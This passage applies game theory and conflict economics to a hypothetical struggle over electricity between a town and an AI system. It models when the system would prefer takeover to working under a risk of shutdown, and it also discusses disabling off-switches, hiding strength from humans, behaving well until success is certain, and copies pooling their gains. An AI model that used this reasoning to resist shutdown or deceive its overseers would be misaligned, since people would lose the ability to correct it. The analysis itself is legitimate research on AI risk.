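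An attack might be worth so little because the fighting would wreck much of what the attacker wanted to seize, or because the victim was useful alive. A data centre might need the town's technicians, for example, and the town might need the system's forecasts to run its grid. But a small reduction in the attacker's payoff is not enough. Salib and Goldstein also consider a payoff of 3999, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one only when the payoff from attacking drops below the 3000 that each side gets in peace, or when peace becomes more valuable than an attack. Salib and Goldstein hope repeated trade could make peace that valuable.

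How much an AI system would lose by destroying its neighbours may depend on which resource it is short of. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a system that can do every job better than people can. If it is short of chips, it may still gain from paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't use up any chips. Hiring people makes less sense if it is short of energy, because they need energy to live and the system could do the work with less. In that case, Salib and Goldstein expect the system to have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark." On this reasoning, the contest between the town and the data centre is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma if they are short of electricity than if the data centre is short of chips.

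The gain from attacking also has to fall for both sides. If a one-sided attack is worth only 2500 to humans but 5000 to the AI system, the system will attack whatever the humans do. Knowing this, the humans will attack too, because they get 1000 if they attack and 0 if they don't. Mutual attack is again the only equilibrium, even though the humans would not attack a peaceful system.

We can remove fear instead of greed by raising the victim's payoff from 0 to 1500. But if the attacker still got 5000, a one-sided attack would produce a total of 6500, which is more than peace produces. That contradicts the assumption that attacks destroy value, so it is more consistent to take the 1500 from the attacker.

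| | AI: attack | AI: restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humans: restraint** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

Both versions are games of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to attack if the other will give way, but would rather give way than fight. In one equilibrium, the humans attack and the AI system gives way, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each side attacks with probability one half, so they fight a quarter of the time.

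The victim's higher payoff represents a world in which surrendering is better than fighting, perhaps because the winner takes only part of what the loser has, or because fighting is so ruinous that even total defeat would be preferable. In an equilibrium where one side gives way, both sides avoid the enormous waste of a mutual attack, but the side that gives way may be dispossessed. It ends with 1500, and we would need to know its no-interaction baseline to tell whether it would have had more on its own.

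For the game to be chicken, a one-sided attack must also leave enough to divide. The attacker has to get more than 3000, or it would prefer peace, and the victim has to get more than 1000, or it would prefer to fight. If only 3999 survives in total, no division meets both conditions. Salib and Goldstein use this arithmetic to argue that legal protection against being shut down would be a fragile way to stop AI systems from attacking.

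Clifton uses the game of chicken to describe a danger he calls a commitment race. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must. An AI system, or the people in charge of it, might likewise hurry to commit to carrying out a threat before its opponent can do the same. If both sides commit at the same moment, neither can back down and they crash. Letting the two sides monitor each other could help them notice such preparations in time, but it would also make commitments more tempting, because a commitment does little to sway an opponent who can't see it.

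Clifton discusses all three games as models of failed cooperation and does not claim that one of them describes advanced AI in general. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that assurance and chicken are possible alternatives, but they prefer the prisoner's dilemma because it has served as a model of many lawless situations, including ones between humans, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a proposed remedy, but it is not evidence that humans and AI systems will be in a prisoner's dilemma. To establish that, we would need to know what each side would gain by attacking.

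### Comparing work with takeover

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates the AI system's side of this comparison. In his model, the system collects a reward *r* at every step while it works under human control, but at each step humans may shut it down permanently, with probability *p*. If it takes over instead, it incurs a cost *C* and goes one step without reward, then collects *r* at every step with no risk of shutdown. As in the model by Turner and colleagues, the system discounts later rewards by a factor γ.

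To be rewarded at a given step, a working system must have survived until then, so each step of waiting multiplies the value of a reward by both γ and 1 − *p*. Adding up all the future rewards gives

value of working = *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

value of takeover = −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, a shutdown risk of 1% per step and a reward of 1 per step, working is worth about 50.3 and takeover is worth 99 − *C*. Takeover is the better choice if *C* is below about 48.7, which is the reward from almost 49 steps of work. Less patient systems are much less willing to attempt takeover. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the shutdown risk is 10%, the limit on *C* is about 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a shutdown risk of 50%, even a takeover with *C* = 0 does not make up for the lost step of work.

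Saklakov also claims that almost every misaligned system, by which he means one whose reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering humans, would have an incentive to take over. He bases this on the theorem by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. But an agent that avoids shutdown when it loses nothing by doing so would not necessarily avoid it when the loss is large. His own examples include a patient, misaligned system that keeps working because taking over would subtract 50 from its reward.

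If humans never shut the system down (*p* = 0), takeover is always worse for it than working. With the other numbers unchanged, working is worth 100 and takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so the system would lose one step's reward even if *C* were 0. In this model, it can gain only safety from humans by taking over. Humans largely decide the shutdown risk, which Saklakov treats as fixed, so the system's choice depends on what they can credibly promise. The following table uses his formulas, with the same discount factor and reward, to show how far humans would have to reduce the risk.

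| Cost of takeover (*C*) | Highest shutdown risk per step at which the system keeps working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.12% |
| 25 | 0.35% |
| 40 | 0.70% |

A town that fears a takeover may instead raise the shutdown risk, which makes an attack more attractive unless it also makes one harder. If the risk rises from 1% to 10% per step, working is worth only about 9.2 to the system, and it would give up as much as 89.8 to take over.

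Humans have difficulty promising an AI system a low risk of shutdown because they could change their minds. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people can credibly promise to keep respecting a system's protection against shutdown as its abilities grow. Humans who expect the system to overpower them have a reason to break their promise while they still can. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

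Saklakov describes the resulting game between humans and the AI system as an assurance game or a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. This description fits only if takeover would leave the system worse off than working. Peace can then be an equilibrium if the humans know that the system has no reason to attack, but Saklakov warns that determining this for a complex system may be computationally infeasible. If takeover would leave the system better off, humans would still prefer to trust a peaceful system, but the system would not remain peaceful, so they try to shut it down first. This lopsided game, in which only the AI system is greedy, ends in conflict.

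### If takeover can fail or bring in more resources

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability *s*, and that a system that fails is shut down immediately and gets nothing. With his main example's discount factor, reward and 1% shutdown risk, takeover is worth 99*s* − *C*, while working is still worth about 50.3. Takeover would then need a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile if *C* is 0, 71% if *C* is 20, and 91% if *C* is 40. Defences that humans can build, such as off-switches that are hard to disable, therefore matter even if they sometimes fail.

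However, a system that expects its chances to improve may wait. Suppose a free takeover has a 50% chance of success today but will be certain to succeed in ten steps. Attacking today is worth 49.5, and working forever is worth 50.3. Working for ten steps and then taking over is worth about 90, after allowing for the risk that humans shut the system down in the meantime. Such a system would behave well for now, and the town could infer little from this about what it would do later. The town would also have a reason to act before the ten steps were over.

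Saklakov's other important assumption is that the system's reward per step stays the same after a takeover, which means that it gains no extra resources. This leaves out most of what Clifton calls greed. Suppose that the system has 60 units of electricity in the region it shares with the town, that it values every unit equally and that a takeover would give it all 100. If 60 units bring it a reward of 1 per step, 100 units bring it about 1.67, and a successful takeover is worth 165 − *C*. Working is worth at most 100, so the system would prefer a takeover that was sure to succeed whenever *C* was below 65, even if the town could prove that it would never shut the system down. A promise not to shut it down would be enough only if the system's goal was satiable and 60 units already met it.

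Relaxing both assumptions at once can change the answer again. With all 100 units at stake but only a 60% chance of success, takeover is worth 99 − *C*, slightly less than working in complete safety. The promise not to shut the system down would work after all, because the risk of attacking would outweigh the extra electricity.

The reward could also fall after a takeover, by an amount that depends on the system's independence, the fraction of its full output that it can produce without humans. If it gained no extra electricity and could produce only half as much without the town's technicians, a takeover that was sure to succeed would be worth 49.5 − *C*. This is less than the 50.3 it would get by working under a 1% risk of shutdown, so it would keep working even if *C* were zero.

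## Modelling a fight between unequal sides

The takeover calculations used a fixed chance of success for the AI system. In an actual fight, that chance would depend on how much effort each side put into winning. Economists model this with a contest success function, a formula that uses both sides' fighting efforts to calculate each side's chance of winning or its share of what is at stake.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as any interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against each other, including nonviolent ones such as lawsuits and lobbying. If the town and the AI system both pay lawyers to argue before the grid regulator, the fees count as fighting effort, as would the cost of guarding or sabotaging a power line.

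### Tullock's contest

The most common formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980. Suppose the town spends *x* on the fight and the AI system spends *y*, and each unit of the AI system's effort is *a* times as effective as a unit of the town's. Then

AI system's chance of winning = *ay* / (*ay* + *x*).

If both spend 10 units and *a* is 4, the AI system wins with a probability of 80%. The winner takes a prize worth *V*, and neither side gets back what it spent, so the average payoffs are

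town = *Vx* / (*ay* + *x*) − *x*

AI system = *Vay* / (*ay* + *x*) − *y*.

Each side does best to raise its effort until one more unit would bring in, on average, exactly one more unit of the prize. Differentiating each payoff with respect to that side's own effort gives

town: *aVy* / (*ay* + *x*)² = 1

AI system: *aVx* / (*ay* + *x*)² = 1.

Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*. Putting that back into either one shows that each side spends

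*x* = *y* = *aV* / (1 + *a*)².

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* derive the same result for two nations. The stronger side spends no more than the weaker one because two effects cancel exactly in this formula. Its effort is more effective, but it is also closer to certain victory and has less left to gain. After subtracting what each side spends on the fight, the town is left with *V*/(1 + *a*)² on average and the AI system with *a*²*V*/(1 + *a*)².

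The table shows the results when the prize is all 100 units of the region's electricity and we measure effort in the same units.

| *a* | Each side spends | Total waste | Town's chance of winning | Town's net payoff | AI system's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 16.5 | 9% | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.01 | 98.0 |

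As the sides become less equal, the fight wastes less and the weaker side loses more. Judging these contests only by their waste would therefore favour the last one, which leaves the town with almost nothing. Against an equal opponent, the town's average share of the prize is 50 units, but its spending brings it below its baseline of 40. When *a* is 10, its average share is 9, far below the baseline even before subtracting what it spends. To average 40 units after spending, the town would have to be the stronger side, with each unit of its effort worth about 1.7 of the AI system's.

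These results depend on what the prize includes. If the town's original 40 units were secure and the two sides fought only over the other 60, the town would end with 55 units against an equal opponent and 40.5 against one ten times as effective. The fight would still waste resources, but the town would keep at least its original 40 units, however strong the AI system became.

Animals show a similar pattern. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* reports that in many species, contests last longest between opponents of nearly equal fighting ability. According to the article, this is because it takes longer to judge which animal is likely to win. The sides in Tullock's contest don't have to find that out. Damselflies are an exception. The weaker male gave up in more than 90% of the encounters studied, but encounters between unequal males were no shorter than those between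 evenly matched ones.

Tullock's contest also assumes that both sides choose their efforts at the same time. If the AI system could visibly spend *V*/*a* first, even the town's first unit of effort would bring in less than one unit, so the town would give up. With *a* at 10, the AI system would spend 10 units and keep 90, instead of averaging 82.6. The waste would fall from 16.5 units to 10, but the town would get nothing.

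### How much is left to luck

A side's advantage matters less if the outcome depends heavily on chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a more general formula that raises each side's effort to a power *m*. With the AI system's advantage included, its chance of winning is

(*ay*)^*m* / ((*ay*)^*m* + *x*^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, or how much a lead in effort improves a side's chance of winning. Suppose *a* is 100, as in the last row of the table, but *m* is one half instead of 1. The town's chance of winning rises from 1% to 9%, and its net payoff rises from 0.01 units to about 5. The waste also rises, from 2.0 units to 8.3, because the town has more reason to fight. Predicting the waste or the town's losses therefore requires an estimate of decisiveness as well as of the AI system's superiority.

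In another formula, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. If the sides are equally effective,

town's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*y* − *x*))),

where *k* measures how much a lead matters. The choice of formula makes a big difference to a side that spends nothing. Under the ratio formula, it is certain to lose to an opponent that spends anything at all. Under the difference formula, it always keeps some chance.

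When the two sides are trying to persuade a judge or regulator, the odds also depend on the quality of the case and the judge's prejudices. Skaperdas and Vaidya include a separate parameter for each. If both sides spend the same, and the evidence favours the town by four to one but the regulator started out four to one against it, the town has a 50% chance of winning.

All these formulas can describe either a side's chance of taking the whole prize or its guaranteed share of the prize. Skaperdas (2005) points out in *Anarchy* that the two are interchangeable only if the sides are indifferent to risk. A town that values its first units of electricity most is not indifferent to risk.

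### The paradox of power

Fighting also uses up resources that could have produced something. The economist Jack Hirshleifer built this into a model that Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, presents in its simplest form. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything that either side produces goes into a common pool, and the sides share the pool in proportion to their fighting efforts. Suppose the town has 40 units of electricity and the AI system has 60, each unit put into production yields one unit of output, and both sides fight equally well. Then

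town's income = *x* / (*x* + *y*) × (100 − *x* − *y*).

In equilibrium, each side puts a quarter of the combined resources, or 25 units, into fighting. The town produces 15 units and the AI system 35, and they split the 50 equally, so the AI system ends up no richer than the town despite starting with 50% more resources.

Hirshleifer named this effect in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). Poorer combatants often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The town has that reason here because the AI system produces most of what the town could take and would get much of what the town produces.

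The next table applies Caruso's equations to other divisions of the same 100 units.

| Initial resources (town, AI system) | Fighting effort (town, AI system) | Income (town, AI system) |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 60 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| 25, 75 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| 10, 90 | 10, 21.6 | 21.6, 46.8 |
| 1, 99 | 1, 9 | 9, 81 |

Once the AI system has more than three times the town's resources, the town puts everything it has into fighting and still can't match the AI system's effort. Incomes are then unequal, but less so than the initial resources. A town with 10 units more than doubles what it has. The paradox of power also improves the relative position of a town with 40 units, but that town still loses 15 of them because the fight destroys half of what the two sides could have produced.

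The paradox also fails under several conditions, some of which are likely to matter in a conflict with AI. Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its advantage when the conflict is decisive enough. If *m* rises from 1 to 4, the income of the town with 10 units falls from 21.6 units to 4.8, while the AI system's rises from 46.8 to 65.9. The AI system, which started with nine times the town's resources, then has almost fourteen times its income.

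The paradox also requires that wealth not make a side better at fighting. *Contest Models of War* says that its own version comes close to assuming its conclusion, since a nation's fighting skill in that model doesn't depend on its resources. An AI system could probably use extra computing power to plan attacks as well as to produce things. Suppose *m* is 1 again, but the AI system with 60 units fights more effectively than the town with 40.

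| *a* | Fighting effort (town, AI system) | Income (town, AI system) | Output lost to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 33.3, 16.7 | 16.7, 33.3 | 50 |
| 100 | 40, 4.5 | 4.5, 51.0 | 44.5 |

An advantage of 100 to 1 nearly eliminated the waste in Tullock's contest, but it hardly reduces the waste here because the town has no safe alternative to fighting. The AI system would get almost everything the town produced, so the town puts all its resources into resistance. Inequality reduces the waste only if the weaker side has a better use for its resources than fighting.

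In Skaperdas's version of the model, the less productive side gives up less output by arming, so it arms more and tends to get the larger share. An AI system four times as productive as the town would make half as much fighting effort as the town, provided that neither side ran out of resources. If the AI's fighting effort were also four times as effective as the town's, each side would get half the pool. Skaperdas warns against taking this inverse relation between productivity and power literally, since it can fail in more general models and some productive sides are in fact powerful. He adds that greater wealth tends to bring more power when the sides are averse to risk or when they produce different goods that are useful together.

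These models cover a single round of fighting. *Continuing Conflict* extends them to two groups that fight continuously over renewable natural resources, and finds that the paradox of power corrects itself. A poorer side's early gains are therefore weak evidence that it will keep gaining.

### Living with an armed opponent

Two armed sides can coexist for a long time if each keeps producing and neither takes everything. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) gives two conditions for this to last without a higher authority. Additional fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns (low decisiveness), and both sides must earn more than they need to survive. Otherwise the arrangement can collapse into disorder or give way to a hierarchy.

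In the production model, decisiveness (*m*) also affects whether each side earns enough to survive. If the town has 40 units and an AI system that fights equally well has 60, each side's equilibrium income is 50/(1 + *m*). That is 33.3 units when *m* is one half, 25 when *m* is 1, and 16.7 when *m* is 2. If the town needs 20 units to keep its hospital and water pumps running, it has enough in the first two cases but not in the third, although neither side has become stronger relative to the other.

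An arrangement in which nobody arms is harder to sustain. Under the ratio formula it cannot be an equilibrium, because a side facing an unarmed opponent could take the whole pool with a tiny effort. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) showed that conflict is still not inevitable, even if the sides meet only once and nobody enforces property rights. Caruso explains that full cooperation is possible in Skaperdas's model only if the formula leaves an unarmed side some chance of winning.

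Under the difference formula, weapons have to be very weak for neither side to arm. If neither side is armed and the pool is 100 units, one unit of fighting effort raises a side's share by about *k*/4 of the pool, or 25*k* units. It also takes one unit out of production, and half of that unit would have belonged to that side. Neither side arms if the gain of 25*k* is no larger than the loss of half a unit, so *k* can be at most 0.02. At that limit, a side that put 10 more units than its opponent into fighting would raise its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%.

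Skaperdas's other condition for full cooperation is that the two sides be about equally productive. If they are not, the less productive side gives up less by arming and may be the only one to arm. It then gets its best possible payoff, while the other side keeps producing without weapons. Skaperdas counts this as partial cooperation and stresses that it is compatible with one side dominating the other. The armed side could take a good deal from the other with little waste. When weapons are effective enough and the two sides are similar enough in productivity, both arm.

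### Hawks, doves and respect for possession

So far, each side has chosen how much to spend. In many disputes, the sides simply choose whether to fight or give way, and they face that choice repeatedly with different opponents. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled such disputes in 1973 with what became the hawk-dove game, a version of chicken for a whole population.

Suppose many towns and data centres share a large grid and compete in pairs for blocks of spare power. A block is worth *V*, and a side that is beaten in a fight loses *C*. A hawk always fights, and a dove never does. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole block, and two doves share it.

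If *h* is the proportion of hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

*h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V* = (1 − *h*)*V*/2.

The solution is *h* = *V*/*C* when losing a fight does more harm (*C*) than the block is worth (*V*). The population stays at this share of hawks because whichever type falls below its share does better and grows in number. If the block is worth more than the harm from a lost fight, everyone fights. With *V* at 20 units and *C* at 50, 40% of the population are hawks and 16% of meetings end in fights. The average payoff is then 6 units, compared with 10 if everyone were a dove.

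Users can avoid these losses by following a convention in which each fights if it already holds the block and gives way if the other does. Each user is the holder in half of its meetings, so it averages 10 units and never fights. A hawk that ignored the convention would average only 2.5 units, because it would fight every holder it challenged. A dove would average 5. Nobody gains by deviating, even though no court protects the holder.

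The opposite convention, under which the holder gives way to the newcomer, prevents fights equally well. Respect for possession works because everyone can tell who the holder is, and the holder needs no moral claim to the power. But the two conventions would affect a town very differently if its baseline depends on power stations it already holds.

Foley, Smead and colleagues tested how well such conventions survive when some players are stronger than others in *Avoiding the Bullies* (2021). They simulated 20 agents that learned over a million rounds which strategies brought higher payoffs. Every agent had a rank, and when two hawks fought, the higher-ranked one received a payoff *f* and the other got nothing. A dove received 0.4 when it gave way to a hawk and 0.6 when it shared with another dove. A hawk that took everything from a dove received more than 0.6.

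When the agents met at random, the conventions held as long as *f* was below 0.4. Above that, the strongest agents earned more by fighting a hawk than by giving way to it, so they fought everyone. The others kept to the convention until *f* reached about 0.7, at which point the top half of the population always fought and the bottom half always gave way.

The results changed when the agents could choose whom to visit. They learned to avoid the bullies, and most of the population kept to a convention however large *f* was. The share of agents that always fought peaked at around 20%. Weaker agents earned more than stronger ones because they attracted more visitors. In a further version, an agent's rank depended on its accumulated payoffs. Strong agents became aggressive, lost their visitors, and then lost their rank. Over time, all agents earned the same.

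This gives the town only limited encouragement. In Foley and colleagues' simulations with partner choice and strong bullies, the only convention that survived was for hosts to give way to visitors. Hosts could sustain this because every agent was also a visitor once per round and could take something back. A town that cannot claim power from the data centre's own supply would always be a host. It also cannot stop sharing a grid with its neighbour as easily as an agent can choose another partner. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that bullies are a greater problem when others are not free to avoid them, and their model assumes that bullies cannot change the game's rules or payoffs.

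### An opponent that can copy itself

An AI system that can copy itself still needs chips and electricity to run each copy, so it still faces the trade-off between fighting and production in Hirshleifer's model. In Tullock's contest, if copying let the AI system produce each unit of effort with a tenth of the resources, the effect on the equilibrium would be the same as if its effort were ten times as effective.

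Assumptions about the harm from losing a fight are harder to carry over from animals to AI systems. An animal that loses may die, but an AI system may be able to restore a lost copy from a backup. Suppose that the AI system therefore loses only 10 units in a defeat instead of 50, while the town still loses 50 and a block of power is still worth 20. If the town defends its block, the AI system gains an average of 5 units by fighting and nothing by giving way. If the town gives way, the AI system gets 20 by taking the block and 10 by sharing it. The AI system therefore fights in both cases, and a town that knows this does better to give way than to fight and lose an average of 15 units. The convention of respecting possession no longer holds, even though the AI system is no more likely than the town to win. Backups would be less of an advantage if fights also wrecked data centres, because the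 AI system would lose the chips that its copies run on.

Copies that share a goal and pool what they gain would also escape much of the isolation that restrained bullies in the simulations. A town that refused to deal with an aggressive copy might still deal with another, not knowing that both served the same goal. The group could then keep its power even if the aggressive copy lost its partners.

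Copying may also make the returns to effort increase, rather than stay constant or diminish. Once one copy has found a way into the grid's control software, the others can use it with little extra effort, so doubling the effort might more than double the effect. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists usually assume *m* is no greater than 1, because otherwise the contest may have no equilibrium in which each side settles on a definite level of effort. If *m* is greater than 1, the simple results for Tullock's contest might not hold. In Tullock's contest and Hirshleifer's basic model, the sides' relative strength is also fixed, but it will change from one round to the next if the AI system uses the electricity it wins to run more copies.

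Hirshleifer's survival condition may apply to only one side. An AI system that is short of electricity can pause some of its copies and restart them later, if someone preserves the files and the hardware. The town cannot pause its hospital for a year, so it may have to give in first in a long conflict that lowers both sides' incomes, even if the two sides fight equally well.

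## Checking whether a bargain can replace the fight

A town and an AI system both have an interest in avoiding a long conflict, even if the AI system would win, because both would lose something by fighting. If both can foresee roughly how the conflict would end, they could agree on a similar division of resources straight away and avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why rational leaders sometimes fail to find a settlement that both sides would prefer, even though every war brings losses.

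### Which deals beat fighting

Suppose the winner of a fight would take all 100 units of the region's electricity. The AI system would win with a probability of 0.4, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10 units. On average, fighting would bring the AI system 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 units and the town 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Any peaceful split that gives the AI system between 30 and 50 units is therefore better for both sides than a fight. If *p* is the AI system's chance of winning, the limits of this bargaining range are

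lowest AI share = 100*p* − AI system's cost of fighting

highest AI share = 100*p* + town's cost of fighting.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so such a deal exists however unequal the sides are. Fearon's proof assumes that the sides recognise that there is a single true probability of victory, that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average result, and that they can divide the stakes finely enough to reach a deal within the range.

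In this example, every deal in the range leaves the town with at least 50 units, above its baseline of 40. But if the AI system had a 0.99 probability of winning and each side would lose only 1 unit by fighting, the AI system would expect 98 units from a fight and the town would expect none. A deal could still avoid the waste of fighting, but it would leave the town with at most 2 units, so the town would lose almost everything it had. Even if each side would lose 10 units by fighting, no acceptable deal would give the town its 40 units once the AI system's probability of winning exceeded 0.7.

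Tullock's contest gives a similar result. If the AI system's effort were ten times as effective as the town's, the town would have only about 17 units even under a deal that saved everything both sides would have spent on fighting and gave it all to the town.

These calculations leave out the cost of keeping the peace, but a side may have to keep paying for defences to deter an attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a state may prefer one costly war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war. A town that had to guard its power lines every night could face a similar choice.

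### When the sides disagree about the odds

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. Suppose the AI system thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, while the town puts its own chance at 0.6. If fighting costs each of them 10 units, the AI system wants at least 60 units and the town at least 50, and the total of 110 is more than the region has. At that cost of fighting, no split is acceptable to both whenever their estimates add up to more than 1.2.

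Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, each must know something that the other does not, such as the quality of its weapons or how long its population would go on fighting. Both have a reason to lie about such things, so telling each other may not settle the disagreement.

Suppose the town thinks it is equally likely to face a weak AI system, which would win a fight with a probability of 0.2, or a strong one, which would win with a probability of 0.6. A weak system would accept 10 units and a strong one would insist on 50. If the town offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the system is weak and averages 30 from a fight when the system is strong, for an overall average of 60. The town therefore does better on average by offering 10 and accepting a 50% risk of a fight.

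A strong system has a reason to correct the town's mistake, but a weak one would gain 40 units by making the same claim, so the claim alone would not convince the town. An AI system can also gain by hiding its strength, if humans would stop a system they knew was powerful.

A neutral mediator could help in this example by proposing an even split. The strong system would accept 50 units, and the town, which also expects 50 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength, would have no reason to refuse. But if fighting cost each side only 5 units, the strong system and the town would each want 55. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that in such cases no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong side can prove its strength only by accepting a risk of war that a weak side would find too high.

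The problem is easier to solve if the sides agree on each side's chance of winning and are unsure only about how much the other minds fighting. Baliga and Sjöström show that dividing the resource in proportion to military strength then satisfies everyone. With a 0.4 chance of winning, the AI system would get 40 units and the town 60. Each would prefer its share to a fight, however little it minded fighting.

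### Indivisible stakes and surprise attacks

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, like the one in which the AI system's task was worthless with fewer than 90 units and it turned down every split that the town could bear. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a war, but he doubts that they often do, because the sides can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide building contracts among their families without a war.

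Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. If a fight would give the AI system everything with a probability of 0.4, the sides can hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting. Both sides prefer the lottery before the draw, but afterwards the loser can refuse to hand over the electricity and fight for it instead. Powell therefore classes indivisibility as a commitment problem.

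An advantage for whoever attacks first creates another commitment problem. The town might be able to cut the data centre's power before the AI system can react, or the AI system might disable the off-switch before anyone reaches it. Suppose that attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, to 55% for the AI system or 75% for the town. Fighting costs each side 10 units, so the AI system expects 45 units from attacking first and the town expects 65. These add up to 110, so no split of the 100 units gives both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. If the advantage were less than 10 points, such a split would still exist.

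Both sides could do better than war if they could bind themselves not to attack. But as Powell explains, a side that negotiates gives its opponent a chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. Baliga and Sjöström add that even a small chance of facing an opponent who is certain to attack can start a chain reaction. Sides that would lose little by attacking do so because they fear the aggressor, sides that would lose slightly more attack because they fear the first group, and eventually everyone may attack although almost all of them wanted peace.

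### When one side is growing stronger

Bargains also fail when one side expects to become much stronger. Suppose this period's electricity is worth 100 and all later electricity is worth 300. The AI system has a 0.4 chance of winning a fight now and will have a 0.8 chance next period. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 10 whenever it happens, and the winner takes all the electricity from then on.

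If they fight now, the town can expect 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 and the AI system 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. The AI system would like to prevent the fight by making the town an offer, and it can immediately give up at most this period's 100. Next period, it could get 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. The town can therefore count on at most 70 of the later 300.

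| | Town | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 230 | 150 | 380 |
| Best peace the AI system can credibly offer | 170 | 230 | 400 |
| A deal both would prefer to fighting now | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The town attacks, even though fighting wastes 20 and both sides would prefer the deal in the last row. That deal would require the AI system to give the town 140 of the later 300, even though by then the system could get more for itself by force. Both sides know all the probabilities and costs, so better information would not prevent the war.

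Powell shows that, in general, bargaining fails in this way if the amount the growing side can secure by force rises by more than the surplus that peace would save. Here the AI system's expected payoff from fighting rises from 150 to 230, an increase of 80, while the surplus is only 20. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.6, the increase would be 20 and a peaceful deal would be just possible. A deal would also be possible if war reduced each side's payoff by at least 40.

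The condition is about how fast power shifts as well as how far. A slow rise lets the sides renegotiate at each step, with little at stake each time. Speed also matters if the deal itself changes the balance, for example because the AI system uses extra electricity to run more copies. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the sides avoid war through a long series of small concessions, as long as each one shifts power only slightly. A concession that causes a sudden jump in power can lead to war. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the benefits, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make fighting certain. If a war would destroy 20% of the electricity, that is a jump of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. A few extra units of electricity would be unlikely to shift power that much, but control of the off-switch might.

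In these models, the declining side starts the war, because the rising side gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. A growing AI system would also gain by waiting, which is some reason to expect it to keep the peace, but it might still start a conflict.

Power can also shift within one side. Suppose a party controls the town council and takes 80% of the town's electricity for its supporters, leaving 20% for everyone else. It has a 50% chance of staying in office in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victory. A war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and the town would have a 60% chance of winning. The town as a whole should then accept any deal that gives it at least 48 units. But the governing party would reject anything below about 71, because it is more likely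 to lose office in peacetime than after a victory, and the AI system would leave the town no more than 68. Powell's model of rival factions therefore predicts a war that the town would have avoided had it acted as one player.

### Are humans and AI especially likely to fight?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that several causes of bargaining failure would be unusually strong between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. A single system or a group of copies could fight without having a government.

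Goldstein's first concern is that the two sides would misjudge the odds. Nobody can infer from a multiple-choice test score how likely an AI system is to win a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. Researchers also have little insight into how AI systems arrive at their plans, and the systems may behave unexpectedly in situations that differ from their tests. Goldstein accepts that none of this leads to war if both sides are equally uncertain. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and he expects some human leaders to dismiss the possibility that AI could resist them. A town that was certain of victory would demand at least 90 of the 100 units, while an AI system that put its own chance of winning at 0.4 would demand 30.

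Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes with sudden jumps in particular abilities. Systems that help to improve AI could speed this up. The sides might even have to bargain over power itself, because an agreement that let the AI system improve itself would weaken the humans, while one that preserved the off-switch would weaken the AI system.

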